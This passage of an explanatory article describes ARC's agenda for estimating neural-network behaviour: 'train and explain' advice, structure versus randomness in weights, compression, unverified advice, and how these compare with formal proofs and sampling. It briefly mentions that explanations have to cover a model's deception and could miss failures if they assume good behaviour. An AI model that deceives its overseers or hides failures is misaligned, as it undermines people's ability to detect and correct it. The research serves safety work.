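Advice is useful only if someone can find it. In a version that ARC calls "train and explain", every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that uses the same random seed and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. It updates the advice as the weights change during training. The error bound then becomes an average over training runs as well as contexts. ARC says that if finding the advice took as long as training, doubling the total time would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

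An ARC researcher described the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026. ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a network, convert that structure into advice that improves the estimator, and use the improved estimator to assess the network's safety.

A simple version would divide the weights into a structured part and a random part. Suppose training adds the same vector to the incoming weights of all 256 neurons in a layer. The layer has 65,536 weights, but 256 numbers are enough to describe the change. The estimator could treat this part exactly and apply cumulant propagation to the rest. The error from the random part might then shrink with width, as it does in an untrained network, but only if the remaining weights behave like independent draws, which training doesn't guarantee. If the advice missed some structure, nothing would limit the resulting error.

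ARC has also considered using compression to separate structure from randomness. It would look for an estimator that works for any weights that cannot be compressed efficiently, and for all other networks it would give the estimator a compressed description of the weights as advice. This relies on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible. ARC calls the approach promising but says it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the compression during training.

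ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice. A training algorithm might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm could record this fact but couldn't give a short proof of it. To verify the advice, the estimator would need more time, by a factor equal to the length of the weights, and ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice. Without verification, users would have to rely on a theorem about the training process as a whole.

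Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, is sceptical of the larger plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and that nobody knows how to make sure it covers deception while omitting unimportant details. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the new plan avoids this choice, because the advice would describe everything the network has learned and the estimator would deal with unstructured details by computing for longer.

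Another difficulty is deciding which facts about the world an explanation may assume. The weights alone can't explain why "Obama" often follows "Barack" in real text, so an explanation has to assume some facts about the data. But if it could also assume that a model always behaves well when asked, it would miss the failures that matter. ARC proposes to prefer simple facts and derive the model's behaviour from them, but it has not yet tested this approach. Another ARC researcher lists this difficulty among their main worries, along with the possibility that noise will obscure estimates of very small probabilities. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director calls the research agenda an ambitious bet.

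### Proof and sampling as alternatives

A formal proof gives an explicit bound that is certain to hold for the particular network, but it is hard to get a tight bound from a proof of manageable length. In the three-input circuit, if we know only that each inner gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, we can prove that the circuit outputs 1 with probability between 0 and 1/4. Narrowing this range requires analysing how the gates are related.

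In a large network, a proof has to account for every interaction that could matter. Suppose a calculation leaves out 100 effects, each of size at most 0.01. A proof that bounds them separately must allow for a total error of 1, because they could all have the same sign. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be no more than about 0.1, but proving this may be very hard. A heuristic argument assumes it without proof, so the estimate is easier to obtain but its error is no longer guaranteed to be small.

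Sampling gives an explicit error bound that fails with at most a known probability. For outputs between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of $N$ independent runs differs from the true mean by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. With 10,000 runs, the chance of an error above 0.02 is less than one in a thousand. The bound holds for any network, trained or untrained, because the randomness is in the choice of inputs. It applies only to the distribution those inputs were drawn from, and it is of little use for rare events.

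ARC compares heuristic estimates with a set of formal proofs by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but made the proof very long. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter, but their bounds were looser. ARC's heuristic estimate for the same transformer used similar reasoning but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the structural proofs did. ARC could compare them this way because the transformer was small enough for its true accuracy to be known.
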